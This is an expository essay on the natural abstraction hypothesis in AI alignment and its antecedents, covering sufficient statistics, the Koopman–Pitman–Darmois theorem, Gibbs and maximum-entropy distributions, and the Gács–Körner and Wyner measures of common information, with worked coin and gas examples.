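# Antecedents of the natural abstraction hypothesis in information theory, physics and ontology identification

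## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the world has low-dimensional high-level summaries (descriptions that use far fewer numbers than a full description would) and that a wide range of minds, humans included, learn to use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed it since 2019, mostly in posts on the forum LessWrong and lately with David Lorell. Parts of it resemble much older work in statistics, physics and philosophy, some of which Wentworth openly drew on.

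His usual example is a gas in a closed box. A mole of gas contains about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, and an exact description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. Nearly all of this is unnecessary for finding the pressure. The ideal gas law, $PV = NkT$, gives the pressure $P$ from the temperature $T$, the number of molecules $N$ and the volume $V$, with $k$ a constant of nature. One mole at 0 °C in a 22.4-litre box has a pressure of about one atmosphere, whatever any particular molecule is doing. This is standard physics, and textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Introduction Gases* treat a few measurable quantities as enough to fix the state of the gas.

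Wentworth asked what makes such a summary good. In *What is Abstraction?*, posted in December 2019, he described an abstraction as a reduced model that discards information but can still answer some set of questions about the original. He then pointed out a flaw in this definition, which is that anything counts as an abstraction of anything if the questions can be chosen after the model is made. He addressed this by observing that some very large families of questions all need roughly the same information, and he called the summaries that serve them "natural abstractions". In *Public Static*, from June 2020, he tied this to distance, proposing that a summary of a thing should keep whatever is relevant "far away" from it, on the other side of many noisy intermediate variables. When someone types 4+3 into a computer, the numbers make a difference a few microns away in the processor, but the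 exact voltages do not.

Little information about a gas survives because each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. An observer who starts with even a slight error soon knows nothing about individual molecules and is left with only the quantities that collisions don't change. In his research statement *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth lists these as total energy (or equivalently temperature), particle count and volume, and adds that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all be in the same position. A gas that hasn't settled down, such as one with a draught blowing through it, takes a few more numbers to describe. The hypothesis is bold because it extends this reasoning from gases to trees, cars and the other things everyday words describe.

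### From three claims to two

In April 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, and LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page still carries his wording from that time. He divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much lower-dimensional than the system can hold all the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
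- Convergence: minds of many different designs come to rely on roughly these same summaries.

Experiments can test abstractability and human-compatibility. One could simulate a physical system in detail, compute what matters at a distance, and check whether the result is small and whether a person would recognise it. Wentworth also hoped to prove theorems about convergence, showing which learners pick up which abstractions.

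Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) divided the hypothesis differently in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review that they discussed with Wentworth in draft. Their universality claim, which covers both human-compatibility and convergence, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Their redundant-information claim is a mathematical one, that natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry. It takes in the part of abstractability that concerns distance. They treat the idea that the universe allows good summaries at all as background.

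A turning gear's rotational speed is an example of redundant information. You can calculate it from any small patch of the gear by averaging the velocities of the patch's atoms and measuring the patch's distance from the axle, and every patch gives the same answer. A single atom's velocity is not redundant, because no distant patch contains any trace of it. According to the redundant-information claim, most information in the universe is like the atom's velocity, and natural abstractions come from the small part that is redundant.

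Chan, Lang and Jenner break universality into several parts. They separate the claim that most minds draw on a common stock of abstractions from the claim that this stock is roughly discrete, with clear gaps between abstractions. They also list the claim that any sufficiently general mind can learn any abstraction in the stock, as a person who has never seen snow picks up the concept after a few encounters, and the assumption that humans and machine-learning models are both minds of this kind. Redundancy can't account for discreteness. A gear's rotational speed and its temperature can both be read off any patch of the gear, but so can three times the speed plus twice the temperature, and nobody thinks in that quantity. Redundancy therefore identifies candidate abstractions without determining which ones a mind will use.

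So either half could be true without the other. Minds might converge for reasons that have little to do with redundancy, such as similar bodies or training data. Or redundancy might describe physical systems well while different minds divide the redundant part in different ways. This matters for tracing antecedents because an older idea may closely match one half and have no bearing on the other.

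Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite word learning as evidence for universality. A small child needs only a handful of examples to learn a new word, so the child must already have ruled out most of the possible meanings. This is good evidence about humans, but rather weak evidence about minds in general, because human brains are nearly identical. The evidence from machines is mixed. Researchers have found many human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes join parts of separately trained networks into one that works. But a 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner cites a 2014 study by Li and colleagues in which some learned features appeared in one network and not in others, and a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations. The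 review also found no theorem that implied universality in any form. Wentworth and Lorell have since proved that, under stated conditions, two agents who make the same predictions can translate certain concepts between them, but experiments are still needed to show whether real learners form such concepts.

One objection, raised in the comments under the 2019 post, is that concepts depend on goals. A reader defined a strand of DNA as "ana" if a certain scrambling function, applied to its letters, yields a prime number. The concept is useless to almost everyone but indispensable to an agent that wants ana DNA. A reply in the same thread granted the point but argued that it matters little, because some compressed information is relevant to a far wider range of goals than other information, and agents with quite different goals will all want it. Universality depends heavily on this, since it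 requires that most minds need to predict similar things. The case for that is stronger for solid objects than for concepts like justice.

Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because alignment means getting AI systems to try to do what people want, and what people want is almost never a physical configuration. They care about their families, status, music and trees, not about quantum fields as such. If a machine's internal model of the world already contains roughly the human concept of a tree, then conveying a goal about trees is mostly a matter of pointing to that concept. If it doesn't, someone has to define trees from scratch in terms the machine uses, and no one knows how to do that. Even if the hypothesis is true, it might not cover everything people value. A reader of *The Plan* argued that concepts like love and humour depend on the particular architecture of the human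 mind, and so may come naturally to few minds other than ours.

### The notions of probability and information behind it

"Relevant far away" and "information that many parts carry" have exact meanings, and a few coins are enough to explain them.

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance. Let $X$ be 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. An outcome of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so rarer outcomes carry more, and the entropy is the average over outcomes:

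$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Because of the logarithm, the entropies of independent tosses add, so two fair tosses have 2 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university notes, writes it as

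$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

where $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty left in $Y$ once $X$ is known. Suppose a friend watches a fair toss and reports it, getting it wrong one time in ten. The report $Y$ has 1 bit of entropy, the toss leaves 0.47 bits of that unexplained, and so toss and report share 0.53 bits. The measure is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

Conditional independence means that two variables carry no information about each other once a third is known. In symbols, $p(x,y|z) = p(x|z)\,p(y|z)$. Suppose two friends watch the same fair coin toss and report it separately, each with a one-in-ten chance of error. Their reports agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. But if you saw the coin yourself, one report tells you nothing more about the other. Knowing a third variable can also create dependence. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding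 Theory*, gives an example equivalent to tossing two fair coins separately. The coins share no information, but once you know whether they matched, either one determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is one bit.

A latent variable is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains relations among the observed ones. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the unknown bias of a die that is rolled many times. The same idea applies to a coin drawn at random from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%. Before any toss, the chance of heads is one half, but after a first head the chance of a second is 82%, because the first head is evidence about the coin's bias. Given the bias, the tosses are independent. The figure is the same as in the example of the two friends because the arithmetic is the same, with the unseen bias in place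 of the toss. The natural latents in the title of Wentworth and Lorell's paper are latent variables that can be worked out from any one observed part alone.

A Markov chain, written $X \to Y \to Z$, is a sequence in which $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$. For example, a friend sees a coin toss and tells a second friend, who then tells you. Once you know what the first friend said, knowing the result of the toss doesn't help you predict what the second will say. Xie's *Lecture 4* uses nearly the same example, in which a binary digit is corrupted twice in succession.

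The data-processing inequality says that information about the start of such a chain can never grow along the way:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information $Y$ and $Z$ together give about $X$ equals both $I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)$ and $I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)$. The term $I(X;Z|Y)$ is zero because the chain is Markov, and $I(X;Y|Z)$ can't be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ is at most $I(X;Y)$. If each step has a one in ten chance of error, the first friend's report shares 0.53 bits with the toss, the second's shares 0.32, and a third's shares 0.20. After ten retellings, less than 0.01 bits remain.

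Suppose the message also names the coin, a penny or a dime, and nobody ever gets that part wrong. After ten friends have passed it on, the message carries almost no information about the toss but still names the right coin. The hypothesis is based on a similar picture of the physical world, in which influences pass from neighbour to neighbour, noise at each step wipes out most details, and the few that get through intact turn up in many places.

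Mutual information takes no account of the computation needed to extract information, a problem Chan, Lang and Jenner stress. Suppose the record of a thousand coin tosses is run through a one-way permutation, a public scrambling rule that computers can apply quickly but can't feasibly undo. The scrambled record shares all thousand bits with the original but is useless to anyone who wants to know how the coins fell. Two minds could likewise hold identical information in forms that neither could translate, which would satisfy a purely information-theoretic version of universality but not help with alignment. When a reader raised a similar worry in 2019, Wentworth answered that he had in effect assumed unlimited computing power and expected a version with limits to look much the same.

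### Three ways to be an antecedent

An antecedent is an earlier idea that resembles part of the hypothesis. Resemblances are easy to find, and they don't show where an idea came from. The documents can show one of three relations.

An idea counts here as borrowed if Wentworth names it in a text that uses it. *What is Abstraction?* names statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from its particles, as a good source of examples. It also uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operation, a notation for intervening on a variable instead of just observing it. Wentworth and Lorell credit the philosopher W. V. Quine with popularising the problem they set out to solve, which is that models that make the same predictions can have completely different internal structures.

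An earlier idea is independent if it closely matches Wentworth's and nothing suggests that he drew on it. This is the hardest relation to establish, because forum posts contain few citations and people absorb ideas from textbooks and forget where they learned them. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that Wentworth didn't draw on the earlier idea.

The last possibility is that someone noticed the similarity only after the new idea was written down. Chan, Lang and Jenner, writing more than three years after the first posts, compare universality to the philosophical view that there are natural kinds, categories that follow real structure in the world. They also compare the redundant-information claim to the information bottleneck, a machine-learning method that compresses one variable while keeping its information about another. Neither comparison shows that Wentworth started from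 these ideas.

Some cases are hard to classify. In 2022 Wentworth defined redundant information as what can still be known about a system's original values after many rounds of redrawing its variables one at a time, each conditioned on the current values of all the others. Statisticians have long used this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, and Wentworth noted the equivalence in the same post. They want the starting values to fade quickly, whereas he was looking for the information that never fades. His acknowledgement shows that he knew of the method when he published, but not whether he began with it or noticed the equivalence partway through.

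## Sufficient statistics: summaries that lose nothing relevant

Statisticians had an exact answer for one kind of problem almost a century before Wentworth asked what makes a summary good. Hand (2015) recounts in *From evidence to understanding* that the astronomer Arthur Eddington thought the best way to estimate the spread of normally distributed errors was to average their absolute sizes. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that averaging their squares is better, because averaging absolute sizes takes about 14% more observations to reach the same precision. Fisher also found that once you know the average square, the absolute sizes add no information about the spread.

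Fisher named this property two years later, in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922). He described the purpose of statistics as the reduction of data, which meant replacing a mass of numbers too large to take in with a few that ideally hold all the relevant information. A parameter is an unknown number that describes where the data came from, and a statistic is anything calculated from the data. A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about that parameter. In modern notation, $T(X)$ is sufficient for $\theta$ if the distribution of the data $X$ given $T(X)$ is the same for every value of $\theta$.

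Statisticians usually check this with the factorization criterion. $T$ is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

$$p(x|\theta) = g(T(x),\theta)\,h(x)$$

where $h$ doesn't involve $\theta$. When you compare two values of $\theta$, $h$ cancels, and only $T(x)$ makes a difference.

Suppose you toss a coin ten times and $\theta$ is its unknown chance of heads. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and a sequence with $k$ heads has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{10-k}$. This probability depends on the sequence only through $k$, so the number of heads, which has 11 possible values, is sufficient. Given seven heads, each of the 120 possible sequences has a 1 in 120 chance whatever $\theta$ is, so learning the order reveals nothing more about the coin.

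The same is true for someone who puts probabilities on $\theta$ itself. If the coin comes from the bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, each head multiplies the odds that it is the first kind by nine and each tail divides them by nine. Seven heads and three tails therefore leave odds of $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, whatever order they came in. Someone who starts by considering every bias equally likely ends with a probability density proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, with mean 2/3, again regardless of order. By the data-processing inequality, no summary can contain more information about $\theta$ than the full data do. A sufficient statistic contains exactly as much, even though it may be far smaller. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin have 10 bits of entropy, while the number of heads has about 2.7.

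The complete data are always sufficient, but they can often be compressed. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that you can calculate from any other sufficient statistic. Cosma Shalizi's notes *Sufficient Statistics* (2025) explain that compressing it any further would lose information. You can find one by grouping two samples together whenever the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every $\theta$. Two sequences with seven heads each have a ratio of one, so they belong in the same group. A sequence with seven heads and a sequence with six have a ratio of $\theta/(1-\theta)$, which varies with $\theta$, so the 11 groups can't be merged any further. Wentworth relies on a second construction, which uses the whole posterior distribution of $\theta$ as the summary. This is also minimal, since every sufficient statistic determines the posterior.

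All of this assumes that the model is right. John D. Cook warns in a blog post, *Sufficient statistic paradox*, that you can't use a sufficient statistic to test the model that made it sufficient. If five heads are followed by five tails, you might suspect that someone swapped the coin halfway, but a record of only the number of heads would give you no reason to.

### When a summary can stay small

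The number of heads is a single number however many times you toss the coin. Few distributions allow this. In 1935 and 1936 Georges Darmois, B. O. Koopman and E. J. G. Pitman worked out which ones do, Koopman's contribution being *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (1936). Suppose you draw independent observations from the same distribution, and $D$ numbers are enough to summarise them no matter how many you draw. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem is that, under certain regularity conditions, the distribution must then have the form

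$$p(x|\theta) = h(x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{D}\eta_j(\theta)\,g_j(x) - A(\theta)\Big)$$

Distributions of this form are called an exponential family. The data and the parameter appear together only in a fixed number of products, so the sufficient statistic consists of the totals of $g_1, \dots, g_D$ over all observations. For the coin, $g(x)$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the total is the number of heads.

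A sketch of the proof begins with the evidence that one observation provides for $\theta$ over some fixed reference value $\theta_0$:

$$\ell_\theta(x) = \ln\frac{p(x|\theta)}{p(x|\theta_0)}$$

For independent observations, the whole sample's evidence for $\theta$ is the sum of $\ell_\theta(x_i)$. A sufficient statistic has to determine this sum for every $\theta$ at once. Suppose we choose $m$ values of $\theta$ so that none of their functions $\ell_\theta$ is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Given enough observations, the $m$ sums can vary independently of one another, so their possible values fill an $m$-dimensional region. But the statistic's $D$ numbers can't smoothly determine a region of more than $D$ dimensions, so $m$ is at most $D$. Every $\ell_\theta$ is therefore a weighted sum of the same $D$ functions plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the formula above.

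The word "smoothly" is essential because without it you could pack any two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536, and repeat this until the entire data set was a single number. A reader raised this objection to Wentworth's later version of the theorem, and Wentworth answered that his proof assumes differentiability. According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), the original proofs by Pitman and Koopman both made a similar assumption, that the density is differentiable in the data and in the parameter.

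The theorem also requires the range of possible observations to be the same for every $\theta$. If observations are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown upper limit, the largest observation is a sufficient statistic of just one number, but the distribution isn't in an exponential family. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the limit changes which observations are possible.

The normal distribution meets all the conditions. With a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean $\theta$, its log-density contains $-(x-\theta)^2/2$, which expands to $-x^2/2 + \theta x - \theta^2/2$. The data and the parameter appear together only in $\theta x$, so the sum of the observations is sufficient. If the standard deviation is also unknown, you need the sum of their squares as well.

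The Cauchy distribution has a similar bell shape but much heavier tails. Its density is

$$p(x|\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\,(1+(x-\theta)^2)}$$

and the logarithm of $1+(x-\theta)^2$ doesn't break up into a fixed number of products. The likelihood of $n$ readings, as a function of $\theta$, is one over a polynomial whose complex roots lie at $x_i \pm \sqrt{-1}$. Anyone who knows the likelihood function can therefore recover every reading. The best possible summary of a thousand Cauchy readings is the list of all thousand, with only their order left out.

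The readings 3.2, 3.3 and 3.5 add up to 10, and so do the readings 0, 0.2 and 9.8. If the errors are normal with a known spread, both sets give the same estimate of the centre, 3.33, with the same confidence. If the errors are Cauchy, the first set still gives an estimate of about 3.3, but the second gives about 0.1, because a stray reading like 9.8 is not unusual.

Pfanzagl (1972), in *Transformation Groups and Sufficient Statistics*, studied families of distributions whose members differ only by a shift or only by a change of scale. He found that, under some regularity conditions, the normal distributions are essentially the only shift family with a continuous one-number sufficient statistic that shifts along with the data, and the gamma distributions are essentially the only scale families with one that stretches along with the data.

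In a 1988 passage that Cook quotes, the statistician Persi Diaconis called this a kind of paradox. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers, but the theorem appears to rule that out unless nature follows special laws that nobody believes in. To get round this, Diaconis suggested that the summary could grow with the data or keep nearly all of the information. The second option is probably closer to what people do when they talk about trees and cars, so an exact theorem is an imperfect guide to everyday abstraction.

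### Gibbs distributions from sufficiency

There is one part of nature where physicists do believe in such special laws. A system that exchanges energy with large surroundings at a fixed temperature follows what physicists call the canonical distribution, due to Josiah Willard Gibbs:

$$p(E|\beta) = \frac{\sigma(E)\,e^{-\beta E}}{Z(\beta)}$$

Here $E$ is the system's energy, $\sigma(E)$ measures how many states have that energy, $\beta$ is $1/kT$ for temperature $T$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is an exponential family in which energy is the sufficient statistic for temperature.

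Mandelbrot (1962), in *The Role of Sufficiency and of Estimation in Thermodynamics*, used this fact to derive the Gibbs distribution without the usual argument from the mechanics of particles. He required that a single number, the energy, be sufficient for the temperature, and the Gibbs form followed under regularity conditions. He connected sufficiency with thermal equilibrium and with the zeroth law of thermodynamics, which lets physicists assign temperatures. He conceded that this approach gives less detailed results than statistical mechanics, but it needs no assumptions about molecules. In Shalizi's summary, the quantities that add up when you combine two systems, such as energy, are sufficient statistics for the ones that equalise when the systems touch, such as temperature.

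Mandelbrot credited the physicist Leo Szilard with having in effect invented sufficiency alongside Fisher, in an earlier paper that was difficult and little read. Szilard had shown that Gibbs's distribution is the only one with a single-number sufficient statistic, again under regularity conditions, and so had anticipated Darmois, Koopman and Pitman in different vocabulary. Physicists and statisticians had reached the same mathematics separately, so a later idea that resembles either group's work may also have arisen independently.

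The second half of Mandelbrot's paper concerns isolated systems, whose energy is fixed and which have no surroundings to give them a temperature. He proposed that the temperature of such a system is a statistical estimate. You imagine that the system was once in contact with surroundings at some temperature, and infer that temperature from the energy. Mandelbrot's 1989 Physics Today article, *Temperature Fluctuation*, explained that two standard formulas for the temperature, Ludwig Boltzmann's and Gibbs's, correspond to two reasonable ways to make this estimate. Boltzmann's formula comes from taking the observed energy as the average, and Gibbs's from taking it as the most likely value.

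For a monatomic gas of $N$ atoms, where $\sigma(E)$ is proportional to $E^{3N/2-1}$, Boltzmann's formula gives $\beta = 3N/(2E)$ and Gibbs's gives $\beta = (3N/2-1)/E$. The two temperatures differ by a factor of three for one atom and by less than 1% for a hundred atoms. For a mole of gas, the difference is too small for any instrument to detect.

Wentworth made a similar distinction six decades later. Chan, Lang and Jenner report in *Natural Abstractions* that he was unsure whether a natural abstraction is the summary calculated from a system or a latent variable that the summary estimates. He thought it was probably the latent variable. In his example, the average energy of the particles in one part of a gas estimates the gas's temperature. In large systems the estimate is so precise that the choice hardly matters.

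### From parameters to distant parts of the world

Fisher defined sufficiency for estimating a parameter of an imaginary infinite population. Wentworth applied the same definition to predicting other physical variables. For a system $X$ and something far away from it, $Y$, the abstraction of $X$ is its minimal sufficient statistic for predicting $Y$. This statistic groups together all states of $X$ that lead to the same probabilities for $Y$. For example, a computer chip may read every voltage above some threshold as a 1 and every voltage below another as a 0. For predicting what appears on the screen, the possible voltages in a working chip then fall into two groups, so the minimal sufficient statistic is one bit. Shalizi's notes describe a related idea, predictive sufficiency, in which a summary replaces the past of a process for predicting its future.

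Wentworth hoped to calculate such summaries by computer, but the obvious method, a full table of probabilities, is infeasible. In his example of a wooden chair, you want the probabilities for the patches of wood in one part given the patches in another. If there are a hundred patches with ten possible states each, the table needs $10^{100}$ entries. An exponential family would replace it with a fairly short formula, so a theorem that derives exponential families from small summaries was attractive.

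The original theorem doesn't apply to a chair, because patches of wood are not repeated independent measurements of the same thing. In 2021 Wentworth generalised it in two steps, first dropping the assumption that the measurements are alike. Suppose a thousand instruments measure the same quantity with normal errors and one more measures it with Cauchy errors. Two numbers are still sufficient: the total of the normal readings and the single Cauchy reading. The Cauchy instrument doesn't fit the exponential form, so the summary must include its reading separately. Wentworth proved that if $D$ numbers are sufficient, at most $D$ of the measurements can fail to fit the exponential form.

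He then dropped independence. The variables now form a sparse network, in which each one interacts directly with only a few others, although it may affect all of them indirectly. If a $D$-dimensional sufficient statistic exists, the joint distribution must have the form

$$P(x|\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{f(\theta)\cdot\sum_{i\notin E} g_i(x_i,\,x_{pa(i)})}\prod_{i\notin E}P(x_i|x_{pa(i)},\theta_0)\prod_{i\in E}P(x_i|x_{pa(i)},\theta)$$

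where $x_{pa(i)}$ stands for the variables on which $x_i$ directly depends, $\theta_0$ is a fixed reference value and $E$ is the set of exceptions. For every variable outside $E$, the parameter acts only through the sum in the exponent. Variables in $E$ can depend on it in any way at all.

Exceptions in a network come in clusters, because an exceptional variable can make its neighbours exceptions too. A variable's neighbours here are its direct inputs, the variables it feeds into and the other inputs of those variables. If no variable has more than $k$ neighbours, there are fewer than $k^2D$ exceptions. In a circuit where each part has two inputs and feeds two others, $k$ is 6, so a ten-number summary allows fewer than 360 exceptions. That is a negligible share of a million parts, but the limit would allow every part of a small circuit to be an exception. The theorem also sets no useful limit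 for a network in which one variable is a neighbour of nearly all the others.

Chan, Lang and Jenner later turned Wentworth's argument into a formal proof, apart from some regularity conditions that they left for others to clarify, and extended it to undirected networks. Wentworth took the result as a reason to expect exponential families in most places where small summaries exist. This reverses the reasoning in Diaconis's paradox, because Diaconis doubted that nature was special enough to allow small exact summaries, whereas Wentworth assumed that small summaries are common and inferred that nature must be special in this way. His inference depends on that premise, but the theorem assumes that a small summary exists and gives no reason to think that a chair or a tree has one.

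### The maximum-entropy conjecture

By May 2022 Wentworth had made a more ambitious conjecture in the post *Maxent and Abstractions*. He proposed that, given a system's high-level abstractions, its detailed state usually follows a maximum-entropy distribution, the most uncertain distribution compatible with certain fixed averages. E. T. Jaynes had already made maximising entropy in this way a general principle of statistical mechanics. Fixing the average energy gives Gibbs's distribution, and fixing other averages gives other exponential families. In Wentworth's version, the quantities with fixed averages are sums of local terms, as a gas's energy is roughly the sum of its molecules' energies. The abstractions play the role that temperature plays for a gas. When a reader asked what a proof would be good for, Wentworth answered that it would make abstractions much easier to compute and to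 use in computations.

A commenter under Cook's post explains the same link by what probabilities represent. If they are physical frequencies, the distribution comes first, and only a few distributions have small sufficient statistics. If they express uncertainty, you can start with the statistic and choose the most spread-out distribution that agrees with it, which will automatically be in an exponential family. That view removes the paradox, but it makes the exponential form a product of the modeller's choice rather than a discovery about nature. Wentworth needed the form to follow from the structure of the system.

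Wentworth offered two arguments and called both partial. In the first, information spreads outward through a series of layers, each surrounding the one before. Each step mixes probabilities, and mixing can't reduce entropy. Everything except the conserved quantities should therefore drift towards maximum entropy. He checked this by computer for small systems but described the argument as hand-wavy. Its main weakness was that it considers only a single line of layers, so it doesn't show that the conserved quantities are sums of local terms.

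Wentworth's second argument combined his generalised theorem with resampling, the repeated redrawing of variables that he had used to define redundant information. It treats the final state as the data and the starting state as the parameter, so whatever survives the resampling is a sufficient statistic. If that statistic is small, and if the final state given the starting state forms a sparse network like the original one, the theorem implies the exponential form, apart from the exceptions. Wentworth also noted that under realistic approximations, the abstractions that survive resampling might not be the ones that matter at a distance.

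The argument failed at the second "if". In his plan update later in 2022, Wentworth was still hopeful about a proof. By the time Chan, Lang and Jenner published their review in March 2023, he had told them that his proof of the sparse-network step was incorrect, that he had no other evidence for the conjecture as he had stated it, and that he put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80%. The generalised theorem still held, but the reviewers reported that its relevance to natural abstractions had become unclear. The first argument didn't depend on the faulty step, but it was only ever informal. The definition of a summary that the hypothesis took from sufficiency has held up much better than the attempt to say what form the summary must take.

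### Relevant to what?

A statistic is sufficient only relative to a target, as Fisher knew. Describing two correlated, normally distributed quantities takes five parameters, but a researcher may want only the correlation, which changes what information is relevant. Fisher also mentioned tables comparing recovery from smallpox among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. One school of statisticians treated the proportion of patients who had been vaccinated as relevant to the analysis and others dismissed it, so they could disagree about the right summary even if they agreed on every number in the table.

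The number of heads, likewise, is sufficient for the coin's bias but not for whether the third toss matched the fourth. Minimality doesn't rule out silly concepts either. Suppose an agent cares only about whether a DNA strand is "ana", meaning that a scrambling function turns it into a prime number. The minimal sufficient statistic is then whether the strand is ana. Sufficiency gives the best summary for any target, however strange, but it can't show that one target is more natural than another.

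The natural abstraction hypothesis fills this gap with a claim about the world, that information relevant to almost anything far away is relevant to almost every agent. But someone still has to decide what counts as a separate thing, and that choice can change the result. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Their positions share information, since each reveals which side the other particle is on. You could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, as physicists often do, and those variables may share no information.

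Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, because interactions are local, and that variables that mix distant patches of space are artificial. The reviewers were tentatively sceptical, because it seemed perfectly reasonable to them to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though this mixes all the particles together. Wentworth's answer is persuasive when applied to a creature whose senses respond to one place at a time, but less so for a physicist or any other mind that can choose its coordinates.

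Even once the target and the variables are chosen, sufficiency determines a summary only up to relabelling. If $T$ is sufficient, so is any reversible function of $T$, including one scrambled by a one-way permutation. This is harmless for ten coin tosses, because the number of heads takes only 11 values and anyone could work out the code. A scrambled summary hundreds of bits long would still be minimal and sufficient, but it would be unreadable in practice.

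Chan, Lang and Jenner concluded that information theory alone probably can't even state universality in the sense that matters for alignment, which requires that people can translate a machine's concepts into their own fairly easily. They pointed out that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had defined universality in terms of the circuits inside neural networks, so his version covers how a network computes something as well as what information it has. They also mentioned existing work on a form of information theory that accounts for limited computing power, which might preserve most of the results. In 2019 Wentworth had expected such limits to change little. In 2023 he agreed completely with the criticism and said he had mainly been working on how minds represent abstractions for the past month.

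## Information shared between parts of a system

A sufficient statistic depends on a target, which someone has to choose. You can avoid that choice by treating two parts of a system alike and asking what information they share. Information theorists found two answers in the 1970s. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, the current mathematical form of the redundant-information claim, have to satisfy both.

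### Two measures of common information

Suppose two companies install cameras at a road junction, and each company's software labels the objects that pass. One system uses the label "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. You can still translate both sets of labels into a shared set (light vehicle, heavy vehicle, person) so that the two translations always agree. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, use this example to introduce a measure that Péter Gács and János Körner proposed in 1973. The Gács–Körner common information of two variables is the entropy of the most detailed variable that you can calculate from either one alone:

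$$K(X;Y) = \max_W H(W) \quad \text{where } W = f(X) = g(Y)$$

Claude Shannon had described a notion of common information two decades earlier, and *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) treats the later proposal as independent of his.

Aaron Wyner asked a different question in 1975. Two microphones record the same speaker, each with its own background noise. You can't recover the voice exactly from either recording, but once you know the voice, one recording tells you nothing more about the other. Wyner's common information is the least information that such an explanatory variable can carry:

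$$C(X;Y) = \min_W I(X,Y;W) \quad \text{where } X \text{ and } Y \text{ are independent given } W$$

The mutual information $I$ always satisfies $K \le I \le C$. The first inequality holds because a variable that you can calculate from either $X$ or $Y$ alone can't hold more information than the two share. The second holds because if $W$ explains all the dependence between $X$ and $Y$, then $X \to W \to Y$ is a Markov chain, and by the data-processing inequality, $W$ must carry at least as much information about $X$ as $Y$ does.

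Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be three independent fair coin tosses, and let $X$ be the pair $(A,B)$ and $Y$ the pair $(A,C)$. Either pair determines $A$, the pairs share one bit, and the remaining coins are independent once $A$ is known, so all three measures equal 1.

Now let $X$ be a fair toss and $Y$ a friend's report of it, wrong one time in ten. All four combinations of toss and report can occur. If $f(X)$ always equals $g(Y)$, then $f(0)$ must match both $g(0)$ and $g(1)$, and so must $f(1)$, which makes both functions constant. The Gács–Körner common information is therefore zero, although the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Wyner showed that the most economical explanation is a hidden bit from which $X$ and $Y$ each differ with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1-\sqrt{0.8})$, or about 5.3%. Two independent errors of that size make $X$ and $Y$ disagree exactly 10% of the time. Writing $h(p)$ for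 the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, his common information is

$$C = 1 + h(0.1) - 2h(0.053) = 1 + 0.469 - 0.596 = 0.873$$

The same pattern holds for two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 0.9:

| Pair of variables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of coins with one coin in common | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two fair bits that differ 10% of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
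| Two normal variables with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.12 |

A sender has to deliver a long series of $X$ values to one receiver and the matching $Y$ values to another, using one channel that both receive and a private channel for each. Wyner's number is the least the sender can put on the common channel while keeping the total sent over all three channels to a minimum. For the noisy report, that minimum total is 1.47 bits per toss, of which at least 0.87 must go on the common channel, leaving 0.30 for each private one.

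The zeros in the table are a serious problem for applying Gács and Körner's measure to the physical world. $K$ is 1 if the friend never makes a mistake, but it falls to 0 if the friend makes one mistake in a million reports. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) contrasts this discontinuity with Wyner's measure, which changes only slightly when the probabilities do. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, so two parts of the world usually have no information exactly in common.

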